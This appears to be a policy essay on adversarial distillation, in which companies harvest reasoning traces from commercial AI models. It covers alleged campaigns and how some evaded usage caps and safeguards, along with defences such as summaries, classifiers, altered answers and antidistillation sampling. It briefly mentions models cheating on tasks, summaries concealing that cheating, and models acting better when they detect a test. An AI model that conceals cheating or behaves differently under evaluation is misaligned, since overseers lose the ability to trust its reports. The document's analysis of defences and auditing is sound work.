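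A developer can limit the unfairness most directly by vetting people only for artifacts that have a clear hazard and no good public substitute. At Larkfield, a student without an institution could eventually download the base checkpoint and most of the preference data without needing approval. For the three restricted artifacts, Larkfield could publish how many applications it accepts from each country and type of institution, and how long its decisions take.

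## Keeping withheld reasoning from leaking through a commercial service

A developer that decides not to publish a preference dataset can keep the file on its servers. Reasoning traces are harder to withhold because a commercial reasoning model keeps generating new ones as it serves customers. The developer has to hide each trace from the customer who paid for it, and a single weakness in how it does this could expose more reasoning than any dataset it might have published. Distillers who exploit such a weakness also choose the questions, so they can collect traces on the skills their own model lacks. The developer's terms of use forbid this, but they are unlikely to deter people who sign up under false names.

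### What US companies and agencies allege

Of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February 2026 accusation, Anthropic attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of this activity targeted coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic describes attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning only in the two smaller campaigns, so the total is not a count of stolen reasoning traces. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

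Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (technical details that accompany each request). Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These claims are specific enough to check against the logs, which Anthropic didn't publish. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, was careful to attribute the judgment to Anthropic, describing the exchanges as ones that the company "judged to be" distillation attempts.

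Google has reported a smaller campaign, which sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* directly targeted hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when the company says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A cap on each account's usage would have missed them, because they sent an average of only four prompts each over those first two days. If one prompt in ten worked, those two days yielded 1,600 traces, more than the 1,000 that were enough to train the *s1* model.

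OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but isn't sure all of the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. DeepSeek had earlier said that the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data came from public web pages. That may be true, but it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic describes.

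The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory in September. They add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies that Anthropic named, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They list the American models that each company allegedly distilled, but don't show their evidence.

Some of the entries can't be right as written. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose reasoning anyone can read. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but these lists add little to what the companies had already alleged.

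### How much distillation explains

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats adversarial distillation as one of the main ways for Chinese developers to catch up, along with industrial espionage and getting more computing power. The security agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, a developer without access to American models would have to spend more than DeepSeek did to get the same result.

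Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, is more doubtful in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to Anthropic's February post. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect. He estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is 8 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. He accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doesn't consider it crucial to these companies' post-training.

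One of Lambert's reasons is that data from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student worse, so using it well takes research. Another is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the developer's own model has to generate the attempts. Generating them takes most of the computation in that training, and another company's outputs can't replace them. But Lambert was writing before the July campaign, and his estimate covers only the traffic Anthropic detected.

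The best evidence would come from training two copies of a Kimi or MiniMax model, one with the harvested data and one with the best free traces, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. Only the accused companies could run that experiment on their own training data, and they have little reason to publish the result.

Distilling from other companies' models is also common outside China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and cites Olmo, which learned partly from closed models. It adds that xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models came up during the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. The alleged Chinese campaigns differ mainly in their scale and use of fraudulent accounts.

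### How developers defend their traces

The first defence is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In an Anthropic test reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore withhold part of the benefit from distillers, and the other defences are meant to stop them from getting the rest.

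Account checks make it harder to sign up under a false identity. Anthropic tightened its checks for students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them. It also looks for groups of accounts that act together, since banning them one at a time achieves little. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bans whole networks together, removing thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week.

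Developers also use classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to screen requests and replies for attempts to extract reasoning. But an honest customer may send the same request as a distiller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that every method of adversarial distillation it describes also has harmless uses. For example, a teacher might ask a model to explain how it graded an essay, and a distiller might ask the same thing to collect the grading criteria. Developers can learn almost nothing about the sender from one such request. Thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts are much more suspicious, but the distillers may already have the data they wanted by the time developers see that pattern.

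A distiller blocked by one company can move to another, so companies share signs of attacks. OpenAI said that the weakness behind the July campaign also exists in other companies' models, and it passed information to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

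The security agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them.

### What the results show

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now harvest 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This is a large improvement, but the figure leaves out any distillers who pass as ordinary customers, because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognizes.

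The remaining 1 to 10 percent could still be useful. If a campaign as large as the one Anthropic reported in February had consisted entirely of traces, a 99% reduction would leave 160,000 of them, more than all of OpenThoughts-114k. With fewer traces, distillers would also have to choose their questions more carefully, and the *s1* results suggest they could do so with a modest loss in quality.

OpenAI tested its defences with six attacking models. O'Shei reports that their success rate at extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, also gives a result for extracting reasoning about the current request. If these are success rates for single attempts, and each success yields one trace, a distiller who wants a thousand traces would need the following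 numbers of attempts.

| Reasoning from | Success before | Success after | Attempts needed before | Attempts needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompts | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 500,000 |
| The current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 | 111,000 |

A distiller would now attack the current prompt, because that takes fewer attempts. The minimum number of attempts needed has therefore risen from about 1,900 to 111,000, which is about 60 times as many, not 270 times as the better-known figure implies. Making that many attempts would also give OpenAI many more chances to notice the accounts involved.

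The test doesn't measure how well the defences would work against a method that none of the six attackers tried, and the July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel. A more convincing test would involve letting outside specialists attack the service for some months, rewarding them for each new method, and reporting how many traces they obtained before OpenAI banned them.

### What hidden reasoning costs customers

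Customers pay for reasoning they can't read. At $15 per million tokens, a request that produces 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer costs 15 cents, and more than 14 cents of that is for the hidden reasoning. The customer can't tell whether the model spent those tokens working on the problem or repeating itself.

O'Shei wants traces to stay visible, even though they aren't always reliable, because a customer with an autonomous agent may lose more than money. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder because it has mistaken the live database for a test copy. The mistake might be obvious in the trace but absent from a summary such as "Cleaning up unused files". The developer can monitor the full trace with its own program, but the developer doesn't know which database the customer cares about.

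Enforcement also hurts some honest customers. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could be up to 1,000 in every million. If 100 of those million requests were real extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, as many as nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. If 10,000 were real attempts, at most about one in eleven would be. For customers to know which case applies, Anthropic would need to publish what share of blocks are mistaken, as well as the false-positive rate. Customers may also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake.

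Anthropic acknowledges these drawbacks, and says some developers had to update their software after it restricted how they could reuse saved reasoning. It also reports that it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away. This is a reason to take the effort seriously, since a company could earn more by letting them continue. But Anthropic also gains if its rivals' models improve more slowly.

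Secretly altering answers could do much more harm than blocking requests. A university testing a model sends thousands of similar prompts and may look just like a distiller. If the service quietly gives it worse answers, the university will publish scores that are too low, and nobody will know why. Distillers are better able to notice, since the agencies' advisory says Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. Anyone building a mathematics or coding dataset can also discard wrong answers automatically. Subtle alteration might therefore mislead honest users more often than the distillers it targets.

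A visible block helps distillers adjust because they know they have been caught, but it also lets innocent customers complain. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its interventions against distillation are visible to users, while its safeguards for some other restricted uses of Claude Fable 5 silently make the model less effective. Anthropic expected those silent safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For distillation, visible interventions seem better unless a developer can show that silently altered answers hurt distillers much more than everyone else.

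### Traces that people can read but students can't use

Some researchers are trying to give customers readable reasoning traces that are bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that works as the model generates text. The model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next token. The method estimates how much training on each candidate would harm a stand-in student model, then makes the more harmful ones more likely to be chosen. The developer can strengthen the effect, but too much of it causes the developer's own model to make mistakes too.

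In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, described results at a setting where the teacher still solved 80% of the problems. Students trained on the altered traces scored about 45%, compared with 62% for students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. Most of the altered text read normally, although fragments of computer code appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expected that people could get around the method by filtering the traces.

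With this method, the customer sees the text that actually led to the answer, because the model reads its own altered tokens as it continues. A trace rewritten after the model has finished may leave out the mistake the customer is looking for. Rewriting may not protect much either, since Griot and colleagues' student models learned almost as well from shortened traces. But the strange fragments this method produces also make a trace harder to monitor, because a customer can't tell whether they come from the defence or from a malfunction.

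### Letting auditors read the full trace

Hiding reasoning traces also limits outside research. Interconnects suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which early research such as *s1* had built on, because it feared distillation. Researchers can study open-weight models instead, but they can't learn from those whether a closed model plans to cheat on a task or whether its summaries omit signs of cheating.

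A developer could answer these questions without publishing the traces by letting auditors compare them, in a secure setting, with the summaries customers see. If one summary in a thousand conceals something serious, auditors who read 3,000 randomly chosen traces have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The traces should stay in the secure setting because 3,000 of them are also enough to train a student model.

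The auditors should choose the sample themselves, because a developer could leave out its worst cases. Customers' traces may contain medical records or private code, so customers would have to agree to include them. Auditors could avoid using customers' data by giving the model their own tasks, but a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use. Traces from customers who volunteer would help auditors check for that difference.
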